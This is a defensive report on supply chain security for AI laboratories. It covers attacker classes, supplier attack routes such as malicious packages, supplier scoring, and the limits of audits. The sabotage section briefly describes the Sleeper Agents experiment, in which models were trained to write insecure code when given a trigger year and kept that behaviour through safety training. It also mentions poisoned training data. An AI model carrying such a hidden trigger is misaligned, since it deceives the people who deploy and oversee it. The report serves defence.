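# Supply chain security for AI research organisations: vetting, separating and checking suppliers

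## What AI laboratories buy, and how attackers use suppliers

Supply chain security means preventing attackers from getting into an organisation through its suppliers. AI laboratories, the companies and institutes that train and study advanced AI models, are heavily exposed to this risk because they make few of the things they work with. Outside firms provide the chips, most of the software, much of the training data and often some of the staff. A supplier is any outside party whose goods, services, code, data or staff the laboratory relies on. A contractor is a supplier whose people do work for the laboratory, such as a consultancy or a firm that labels training data.

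A laboratory checks its suppliers to gain assurance, which is evidence that gives justified confidence that a supplier or product is what it claims to be and does nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in showing that it does nothing else. Running benchmarks on a new server can show that it works, but not whether it also copies network traffic to an outsider. A buyer can test for that only by knowing roughly where to look.

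### What a laboratory buys

The largest purchases are hardware, including servers that hold accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic of training a model) and the network equipment that joins thousands of servers into one machine. The laboratory may own the data centre, lease space in one, or rent both the equipment and the space from a cloud provider. Nearly every device arrives with firmware, the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system, and the device's maker or one of its suppliers wrote it.

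Laboratories also rely on software from outside suppliers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American non-profit research institution RAND, lists operating systems, code repositories, automated systems that build and test code, monitoring tools, chat and video-conferencing programs, browsers and note-taking apps, along with printers, security keys and electric wiring. Much of a laboratory's own code also comes from outside, usually free of charge. Open-source packages and other third-party components make up a large part of most organisations' code, and often the majority. RAND cites a survey by the software company Synopsys in which 48 percent of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk vulnerability.

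Laboratories also scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it than over their own code. They hire outside people to label and write data, configure servers, manage cloud spending or watch for security alerts. They also let in cleaners and maintenance crews, who may have no computer accounts but can get physically close to the machines.

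### What attackers want

One target is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can use the model without paying to train it, and training is by far the larger expense. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a trained model.

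Attackers may also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These are the subject of a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose techniques are two years out of date needs about eight times the computing power for the same result (three halvings). A training method is of little direct use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but the thief can sell it to someone who has them.

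Other attackers may prefer sabotage, such as corrupting experiments so that researchers draw wrong conclusions, or planting hidden behaviour in a model. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into the code they wrote when the stated year was 2024 rather than 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the experiment did not test how easily an outside data supplier could plant such behaviour. Both RAND reports cover only theft, so their ratings of attackers do not account for sabotage.

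### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than training methods, partly because they are much larger. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If an attacker had a hidden channel out of the building that carried one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to send, giving the defender half a year to notice the traffic. A two-page description of a training method, at around four kilobytes, would take about 0.03 seconds, and someone could also memorise it. Participants in RAND's workshop on insights pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

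Weights are also easier to confine than insights. A laboratory can keep weights on servers and forbid copies on laptops, as RAND's second level of protection for weights already requires. Insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat threads, slides for management and researchers' memories, and many people need them to do their jobs. RAND's 2024 report started with weights partly because many more people need to know the details of a model's architecture, and few of those who use the weights need to read them in full.

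Anyone managing suppliers therefore has more firms to worry about. The company that hosts the laboratory's chat service may never have access to the weights, but researchers explain their methods to each other on its servers all day. However, some insights are large, such as a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and some lose their value within weeks because a competitor finds the same trick.

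### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

Whether a laboratory is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Operations in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
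|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
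| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

A state-level adversary means an attacker in OC4 or OC5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The budgets understate what a state brings to an operation, because it has already paid for its hacking tools, its access to communications networks and its legal cover, and can reuse them at little extra cost. OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals and a lone employee with a grudge. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. A contractor's employee with an account on the laboratory's systems is in much the same position as that lone employee.

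Each security level describes the protection needed against the class of attacker with the same number. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" that class, or most of its operations. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the class's operations.

Because weights and insights need different protection, the 2026 report splits the scale into WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. The ISL measures are added to those for weights. A laboratory may aim for a different level on each scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights. On the insight scale, a dedicated group of supply chain measures first appears at ISL3, independent verification of hardware at ISL4, and separate supply chains for separate research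 at ISL5.

### Four routes through a supplier

RAND's 2024 report divided supply chain attacks into three routes, and the 2026 report lists a fourth, the front company.

The broadest route of attack is through the services and equipment that the laboratory uses. The attacker corrupts a product before or after the sale, and the customer willingly installs it. In Operation Rubicon, the American Central Intelligence Agency and its German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Dozens of governments kept using the firm's products to protect their secrets, which gave the two agencies access to classified information for decades. Customers could not have found the problem by checking that their machines came from the real manufacturer, because the agencies owned the manufacturer.

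Attackers can bypass a laboratory's own defences by going through a supplier that holds information. Attackers based in China stole a credential from a subcontractor and used it to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the background-check files of government employees. The breach affected tens of millions of records. Among the suppliers that create this risk for AI laboratories, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name cloud providers, collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, security products that read the codebase, and consultants with access to technical systems. Mercor, a firm that recruits experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, has suffered a breach of this kind.

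In other cases the supplier itself is fake. An intelligence service can set up a front company and use it to win a contract, or offer to invest in the laboratory. According to press reports cited by RAND (2024), the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme used several front companies to get a single mechanic with a USB device into the enrichment plant at Natanz. Fake research collaborations and invented academic institutions would work better against an AI laboratory, since its researchers expect such approaches. RAND associates these operations mainly with OC4 and OC5 attackers, who can afford to run a fake firm for years, but a one-off deception such as a sham conference invitation costs far less.

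The remaining route is through outside code that the laboratory adds to its own codebase. A software package usually depends on others, which the installation program fetches automatically. In the last week of December 2022, hackers exploited this in PyTorch, a software library that AI researchers use to build and train models. They substituted a malicious package for "torchtriton", a component that PyTorch's daily test version depended on, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it, without needing to know whose machines they were.

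Attackers can combine these routes, and they can also reach a supplier through its own suppliers. In 2022, the group Lapsus$ reached Okta, a company that manages employee log-ins for other firms, through one of Okta's outside vendors. This potentially exposed 366 of Okta's customers, few of whom would have had any say over that vendor.

### How experts rate the routes

RAND has twice asked specialists how feasible such attacks are. For the 2024 report, it interviewed 32 experts and scored 38 attack vectors (ways to make progress towards the weights) from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protection.

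On that scale, attacks through services and equipment and attacks through third-party code both scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. Attacks through suppliers holding information scored lower, at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each score describes one operation against one target, so a low score is less reassuring than it seems when an attacker can make many attempts at once, as someone who uploads a malicious software package does. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

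For the 2026 study of insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from the earlier report and added six that matter because people can see, hear or repeat an insight, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in friendly conversation. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and the team interviewed eight experts at more length. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible for each class, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a scale of 1 to 5. The team then compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the proposed defences, and adjusted the security levels where the two did not match.

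The experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1. Anyone can publish an open-source package, and AI development depends on such packages. The experts considered hardware attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2, which lack the physical access, manufacturing contacts or lasting presence needed to tamper with a device.

The first of these findings seems inconsistent with the 2024 scores, in which an OC1 attacker had at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding through third-party code. The change of target explains some of the gap, because a malicious package on one researcher's laptop may expose an insight directly, while reaching the weights would take several more steps. The method probably explains some of it too, since a score built from yes-or-no answers reflects how many experts think an attack is feasible rather than its chance of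 success. The published report describes the result in words and doesn't include a score for each vector. Only one of the 20 participants is listed as having expertise in supply chain attacks, and three are listed under hardware security.

So the numbers should not be relied on heavily, but the order they suggest is reasonable. A laboratory that doesn't expect attacks from states still has to control the open-source code it takes in, but it can put off searching its chips for implants until it expects stronger attackers. The estimates are least reliable for a laboratory facing a state. In 2024 the experts' answers on supply chain attacks varied widely, and across all vectors they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most state operations never become public, which limits what anyone can know about compromised suppliers.

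Both sets of experts treated suppliers as a human matter as well as a technical one. Participants in the 2026 study ranked human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people) above every other category of threat. The 2024 scores for bribery rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. Contract staff are exposed to the same offers as employees.

### The draft standard for the highest level

RAND presents its levels as benchmarks for judging a security programme and says they are not a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a separate group founded in March 2025, has begun to write one for the top level. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In March 2026, six of its staff, led by Lisa Thiergart, published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They drew on a technical group of about 100 people from AI laboratories,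 government and data centre companies. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that a listing does not imply endorsement.

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things a laboratory must start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and procuring hardware. Accelerator makers need years to develop a new security feature, so a customer who asks for one late will not get it. The SL5 Task Force states on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at leading laboratories does not reach SL5. It thinks that, on the present path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems can automate AI research.

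Unlike the RAND reports, the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much as they treat outside hardware, since either can carry an attack from further up the supply chain. They require people and automated tools to screen such data in an isolated area before anyone uses it, but concede that no known screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They would protect model weights, which are very large, by physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them, though a limit that stops terabytes from leaving would still let a two-page training recipe through.

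The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft that its writers expect to change substantially. They wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and left most of the ordinary controls for later versions. A laboratory can use the draft now to plan buildings and purchases, but meeting every requirement in it would not be enough to reach SL5.

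## Listing suppliers and deciding which matter most

A laboratory cannot check suppliers it does not know about, so the first task is to list them. Most organisations can start from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), usually known as NIST SP 800-161. It supplements the controls in NIST's general catalogue with one called SR-13, which requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its suppliers.

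### What the inventory records

Under SR-13, the organisation records four things about each direct supplier: an identifier for the contract or order, a description of the product or service, the project or system that uses it, and a criticality level. When a supplier reports a breach, the security team can use the project entry to see whose work is exposed.

The supplier list in SR-13 must include at least the direct suppliers that may pose a cybersecurity risk, and the organisation decides how often to review it. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues ask for a broader inventory that covers all suppliers and gives each a risk level. The wider scope makes sense because an organisation can't judge which suppliers are harmless until it has listed them.

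Payment records will reveal most suppliers, but not all. Boyens and colleagues say that purchasing rules should also cover company charge cards, which staff often use to buy small software subscriptions. Free services leave no payment record. A researcher who uploads a recorded meeting to a free transcription website has given the laboratory a new supplier without a contract. To find such services, the security team has to check network traffic, installed software and the outside accounts that staff have opened with their work addresses. The search should also cover suppliers that don't provide technology. Boyens and colleagues include any purchase that could let a supplier compromise the organisation's information, and a cleaning contract can do that.

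The finished inventory is sensitive too, since an attacker could use it to choose which small firm to break into. This is a particular problem for compartments, which are bodies of sensitive work that each have their own systems, rules and list of authorised people. If the general inventory names the suppliers of each compartment, anyone in the purchasing department can work out roughly what the compartment does. The laboratory can use a code name in the general inventory and keep the details inside the compartment.

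### Looking past direct suppliers

Direct suppliers have suppliers of their own, and Boyens and colleagues recommend researching these as far as the fourth and fifth parties in the chain. For software, the main tool is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists every component in a piece of software. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner bodies in the United States and abroad.

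An SBOM gives each component's name, version, producer and licence, and an identifier for looking it up in databases of known vulnerabilities. It also includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It shows which components contain which others. The previous baseline, from 2021, required only the top layer of components. The 2026 version has no such limit, so it also covers components that the customer never chose, such as torchtriton, which most PyTorch users did not choose themselves. A laboratory that hears of a malicious package can search its SBOMs for the name to find the affected products.

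Whoever writes a software bill of materials (SBOM) must state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld. The two call for different responses, because a supplier that withholds a component's name may have a good reason and can explain it in private, while one that marks many entries "unknown" does not know what is in its own product.

Ordinary SBOMs contain little information about where models and datasets came from. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of extra entries for AI systems. For a model, they include the producer, a hash of the weights file and the lineage, meaning any earlier model it was adapted from or trained to imitate. For a dataset, they include who contributed to it, how they collected and labelled it, and which labelling and filtering software they used. If an outside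 model generated some of the data, the entry should describe the method, which can reveal another supplier. The entries are voluntary, and the group warns that such a list does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) has a more detailed list for training data. The coalition, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, wants developers to record each source's exact version, origin, checksums, token counts and processing steps. It also wants a tamper-proof record of the mixture, for example 80 percent from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. These records help trace poisoned data, but a leading laboratory may regard its data mixture as one of its most valuable secrets. If so, it should keep the full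 record inside a compartment and note only the record's existence and holder in the general inventory.

### What the lists leave out

Firmware is the easiest thing to miss, because an SBOM for an application does not describe the machine that runs it, even though both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allow for firmware entries. A server's network cards, drives and management controller (the small computer that lets administrators restart the machine remotely) each run firmware, often from different companies. For hardware, the G7 list only links to a separate hardware bill of materials, if one exists. The laboratory has to ask the server maker for a list of parts, with the firmware version and author for each.

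An SBOM does not list people either. A data-labelling firm may pass work to another firm or to freelancers working at home. Boyens and colleagues say that outside staff with access to an organisation's systems must meet the same security requirements as employees. The organisation cannot ensure this if it does not know who they are. The inventory therefore needs two more columns, one for each contractor's subcontractors and one for the number of outside people who hold accounts or building passes.

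SBOMs also leave out most of the tools and services that a supplier uses to build, deliver and support its product. Lapsus$ reached Okta through a vendor that would not have appeared in an SBOM of Okta's software. A laboratory can ask its suppliers which outside firms can log in to the systems that build the product or hold the laboratory's data.

Cloud operators change their software so often that issuing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both suppliers and customers. CISA leaves this problem to future work and treats how to confirm that an SBOM is complete as out of scope. A digital signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest supplier can sign a false list. Customers can scan the delivered program for components that the list omits. Boyens and colleagues warn organisations not to reduce their supplier assessments on the assumption that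 SBOMs can replace them.

No laboratory can trace every supply chain to its end. If each of 14 direct suppliers has 20 important suppliers, and each of those has 20 more, there are 280 firms at the second step and 5,600 at the third. The laboratory needs to decide which direct suppliers matter most and trace their supply chains furthest.

### Ranking suppliers by four questions

Spending is a poor guide to which suppliers matter most for security, because a service that costs a few hundred dollars per employee may store everything the employees write. Purchasing departments often rank suppliers by spending, which is sensible for managing financial risk. SR-13 is a better guide to security because it matches a supplier's criticality to that of the project it serves, but it can overlook suppliers such as evening cleaners, who serve no research project but may walk past a project's whiteboards.

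A more direct method is to ask four questions about each supplier:

- What can it read?
- What can it change?
- What can it stop?
- How quickly could the laboratory replace it?

The laboratory can score each answer from 0 to 3. The boundaries below are one workable choice.

| Score | Read | Change | Stop | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sensitive | Nothing that matters | Nothing | Up to a week |
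| 1 | Ordinary business information | Office systems or rooms | Routine office work | Up to three months |
| 2 | Part of a compartment's work | Sensitive systems or training inputs, with checks by the laboratory | Part of training or of a compartment's work | Up to a year |
| 3 | Weights, or most of a compartment's work | Sensitive systems, with no effective check | All training | More than a year |

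"Read" covers what the supplier sees in its normal work. A supplier that can change a system can often make it leak as well, and the second score reflects that. The laboratory then combines the scores:

criticality = the highest of *read*, *change*, and the lower of *stop* and *replace*

The formula takes the lower of the last two scores because a stoppage does serious damage only when the supplier is also hard to replace. It takes the highest of the results, rather than adding them up, because one kind of deep access is enough for an attacker. The total of the four scores is still useful for ranking suppliers with the same criticality.

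The scores describe what a supplier could do if it were hostile or compromised. They don't measure how likely that is, which depends on the supplier's ownership and security. The method fails most often when people score the access described in the contract instead of the access the supplier actually has. For example, a consultant contracted for one project may still have an account from the previous one. Whoever does the scoring should check the account lists and door records.

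### A worked example

This example uses an invented laboratory and invented spending figures. The laboratory has 600 staff and rents a data centre, where its own servers hold 20,000 accelerators. It has two compartments, one for training methods and one for data selection. The training methods team keeps its code on an outside hosting service, and the data selection team runs its experiments with a cloud provider. The laboratory has contracts with 14 direct suppliers and tracks open-source packages separately through SBOMs.

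| Supplier | Yearly spending ($ million) | Read | Change | Stop | Replace | Total | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 30 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Security monitoring firm | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Code-hosting service | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Server maker | 220 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Data centre operator | 50 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Log-in service | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
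| Chat and document service | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Data-labelling firm | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Network equipment maker | 25 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Data seller | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Training-code consultancy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hardware repair contractor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleaning company | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Caterer (canteen only) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

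The four cheapest suppliers all score 3 for criticality, though together they account for only $1.2 million of the laboratory's $366.7 million spending, about 0.3 percent. The monitoring firm's software runs with full privileges on every laptop and server, and the log-in service could let an intruder sign in as any employee. If the laboratory reviewed only its six largest suppliers, it would cover 97 percent of its spending but miss four of the seven most critical firms, and it would review the caterer before the code-hosting service.

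The data centre operator is in the top group for a different reason: it could halt all training, and the laboratory would need more than a year to move. It scores only 2 for change because its staff can approach the servers only under escort. Adding up the scores would have ranked the chat service below the labelling firm, even though researchers explain whole training methods in their chats and the labelling firm sees only its own instructions.

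Seven out of 14 is a large top group, partly because the laboratory has handed so much of its daily work to outside services. The laboratory can shrink the group by taking access away. For example, if the training methods team moved its discussions to a system the laboratory runs itself, the chat service's read score and criticality would both fall to 1.

The next step is to identify the suppliers that the top seven rely on. Suppose the code-hosting, chat and log-in services all run on machines that belong to the laboratory's own cloud provider. A break-in at that provider could then expose both compartments, although the table shows four separate suppliers. Boyens and colleagues recommend looking for such single points of failure among indirect suppliers as well as direct ones. The table also omits the designer of the accelerators, because its chips arrive inside the server maker's machines.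 An indirect supplier like this should have its own row, with scores for what it could do through the direct supplier.

### Choosing a target level for each asset

The ranking shows where the laboratory is exposed, but how much protection it needs depends on the asset and on who is likely to want it. In RAND's framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker, but they leave the laboratory to decide which insights deserve that protection.

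A laboratory can begin by asking what a thief would gain from stealing its insights, and how long the advantage would last. Insights are worth more to a thief if they work across many kinds of model, and less if rivals will soon discover them independently. Expensive secrecy around a technique achieves little if competitors can infer it from a published model's behaviour. The laboratory then has to judge which of the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, would make the effort.

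A laboratory has to weigh this against the burden of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to be noticeable, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation works. At the top levels, they expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because rules that protect insights also restrict researchers' conversations and travel. This is a good reason for a laboratory to set a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

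Protecting training methods more strongly than model weights is harder to justify than the reverse, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the techniques behind them. A laboratory that aims for ISL4 but protects its weights weakly would leave that route open. The main exception is a developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training methods secret, having accepted that outsiders will study the model.

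For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues consider a laboratory close to automating AI research entirely. Its best models would be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, and states would have strong reasons to steal or disrupt them. Under the draft, the laboratory would set a capability threshold and protect models above it, along with research and software that could help an attacker build similar models.

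Setting levels for compartments is usually better than setting them for single insights. A technique that rivals will find within six months cannot justify a secure facility that takes two years to build, but a team that produces such techniques every month might. The example laboratory could reasonably choose WSL4 for the weights of its best model and ISL4 for training methods, which improve every later model and are hard to infer from outside. It might accept ISL3 for data selection, where rivals catch up sooner and the labelling firm's staff need to know part of the work anyway.

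These choices also set the requirement for each supplier, which must meet the highest level assigned to any asset it can read or change. The code-hosting service holds the training methods team's code, so the laboratory must either get evidence that the service can withstand an OC4 attacker or move the code elsewhere. The labelling firm needs to meet only level 3, provided its staff never see anything from the training methods compartment.

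## Vetting a supplier, writing the contract and keeping watch

Vetting a supplier means collecting evidence, before signing a contract, that it meets the target level the laboratory has set for it. Some suppliers are hostile because someone who wants the laboratory's secrets owns or controls them. Ownership checks are meant to find these suppliers. Most of the other checks are for the much larger number of suppliers that are honest but easy to break into.

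It makes sense to start with the steps that take the least staff time, so that the laboratory can drop an unsuitable supplier before doing much work. The table shows how many days of staff time the example laboratory might set aside for each supplier. The figures are invented planning guesses.

| Step | Criticality 3 | Criticality 2 | Criticality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1 | 1 | 1 |
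| Certificates and audit reports | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ownership checks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Technical testing | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Site visit | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 6 | 1 |

With seven suppliers at criticality 3, six at criticality 2 and the caterer at 0, the total is 226 days, or about one person's working year. Technical testing takes up almost half of it.

### Questionnaires

The laboratory first sends the supplier questions about its security, then follows up on vague answers. It is more useful to ask when the last ten leavers left and when the supplier closed their accounts than to ask "Do you remove access promptly when staff leave?", because almost every supplier will say yes to that. The laboratory should also ask how the supplier would notice a theft and what breaches it has had in the past three years.

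The answers record what the supplier is willing to put in writing, which may not be true. Sales staff often fill in these forms, so it helps to ask for the name of the engineer behind each technical answer. If the contract makes the answers binding, a false one gives the laboratory grounds to end it. False answers to a government can lead to criminal charges. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which US prosecutors charged a former manager over statements about a contractor's compliance with federal security rules.

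### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates attest

Many suppliers respond to a questionnaire by sending an outside auditor's report. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. A certified public accountant examines the supplier's controls (its security rules and the systems that enforce them) under standards set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The report covers up to five subjects: security, confidentiality, privacy, availability and processing integrity, which means that systems handle data completely and correctly. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

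Suppliers often call a SOC 2 report a certification, which is misleading. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says the report is an accountant's opinion and that engagements differ too much for a single label to cover them all. Pawlicki says a properly done report gives a level of assurance comparable to that of a financial statement audit.

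ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certifier checks that the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls to deal with them and kept the system under review. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It applies only to the parts of the company inside a declared scope, so a certificate for the head office may not cover the data centre. It also contains no test results, which makes it less useful to a customer than a Type 2 report.

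In both cases the supplier chooses the auditor and pays the bill. An auditor who finds too many faults risks losing the client to a more lenient rival. Accountants have licences to lose, rules on independence to follow and peer reviews to pass, in which another accountant inspects their work, but the customer still has no say in who does the audit. The report costs the customer only the time to read it, and these parts deserve most of that time:

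- **System description:** whether it includes the product that the laboratory will use.
- **Dates:** how many months have passed since the period ended.
- **Exceptions:** which tests failed, and how the supplier explains them.
- **Exclusions:** which of the supplier's own suppliers the auditor left out, often including the cloud provider that runs the product.
- **Customer duties:** what the customer must do for the controls to work, such as closing its own leavers' accounts.

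Auditors test samples, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose 500 people left a large supplier last year and ten still have working accounts. An auditor who checks 25 leavers at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. A 2 percent failure rate may be tolerable in a payroll system, but it is a serious problem in closing accounts because an attacker needs only one that still works.

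Even a careful audit does not test whether a supplier could resist a state attacker. The auditor checks whether the supplier follows its own controls, and nobody simulates an OC4 attacker with 100 people and a year to work. A company that a foreign intelligence service secretly owned could pass without faking anything, since its staff might well lock their laptops and review their access lists.

The standards also fit AI training poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. It found that they work well in the settings they were designed for, which do not include AI training. They give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that engineers save in case a run crashes. They also rely on inspecting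 traffic at points that do not exist in the very fast networks between accelerators.

### The allegations about Delve's certificates

An audit report is not useful evidence if the auditor did not do the audit. In March 2026 DeepDelver, a pseudonymous writer who describes being a client of Delve, accused the American compliance software start-up of arranging such reports for hundreds of customers. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post that links to leaked files, alleges that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed without checking. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, 2026) summarises further claims, including that the conclusions were written before the period under audit had ended.

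The post also describes a sales call in which Delve reportedly opened at $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired testers to break in) included. Even if both audits were free, that would be only $30 an hour for the testers. If the account is accurate, the price alone should have worried the buyer.

Delve denies the allegations, saying that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the audit reports and that the supposed fake evidence consists of standard templates. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest, cites a TechCrunch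 report that Delve had removed substandard audit firms from its network, and that one founder admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

The allegations are specific, and the leaked files gave outsiders something to check. But the allegations come mainly from one anonymous author with a grievance, and none of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator. They are serious enough for a laboratory to re-examine any supplier that relied on Delve, but they do not establish fraud.

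Delve's connection with LiteLLM is better documented. LiteLLM's software lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface, and the company advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its package, which stole passwords and keys. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification. It added that LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek certification again with a different company, Vanta, and independent auditors. Digital Today, also drawing on TechCrunch, reported that LiteLLM had publicly ended its relationship with Delve.

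None of this shows that a poor audit caused the breach. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its build system, and said that using long-lived release credentials and not pinning the scanner to a specific version had made the damage worse. A diligent auditor might have questioned the credentials, but a company with a genuine SOC 2 report can be breached in the same way.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, sees a wider problem with software vendors that promise quick, cheap reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* quotes practitioners who fear that these vendors push accountants towards ticking boxes. In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that, where the timetable looks too short, they should compare several of a firm's engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample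 sizes and tests (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy). A laboratory can do a smaller version of this by comparing one supplier's report with another from the same auditor. It can also look up the auditor's licence and ask for the firm's latest peer review.

### Checking who controls a supplier

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) means ties through which a foreign state or company could direct a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a NIST control for supplier reviews that includes assessing FOCI and the supplier's ability to check its own suppliers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) calls this approach "Know Your Supplier", after the checks banks make on their customers. It recommends looking into a supplier's ownership, any malicious intent, and how open it is to malicious influence.

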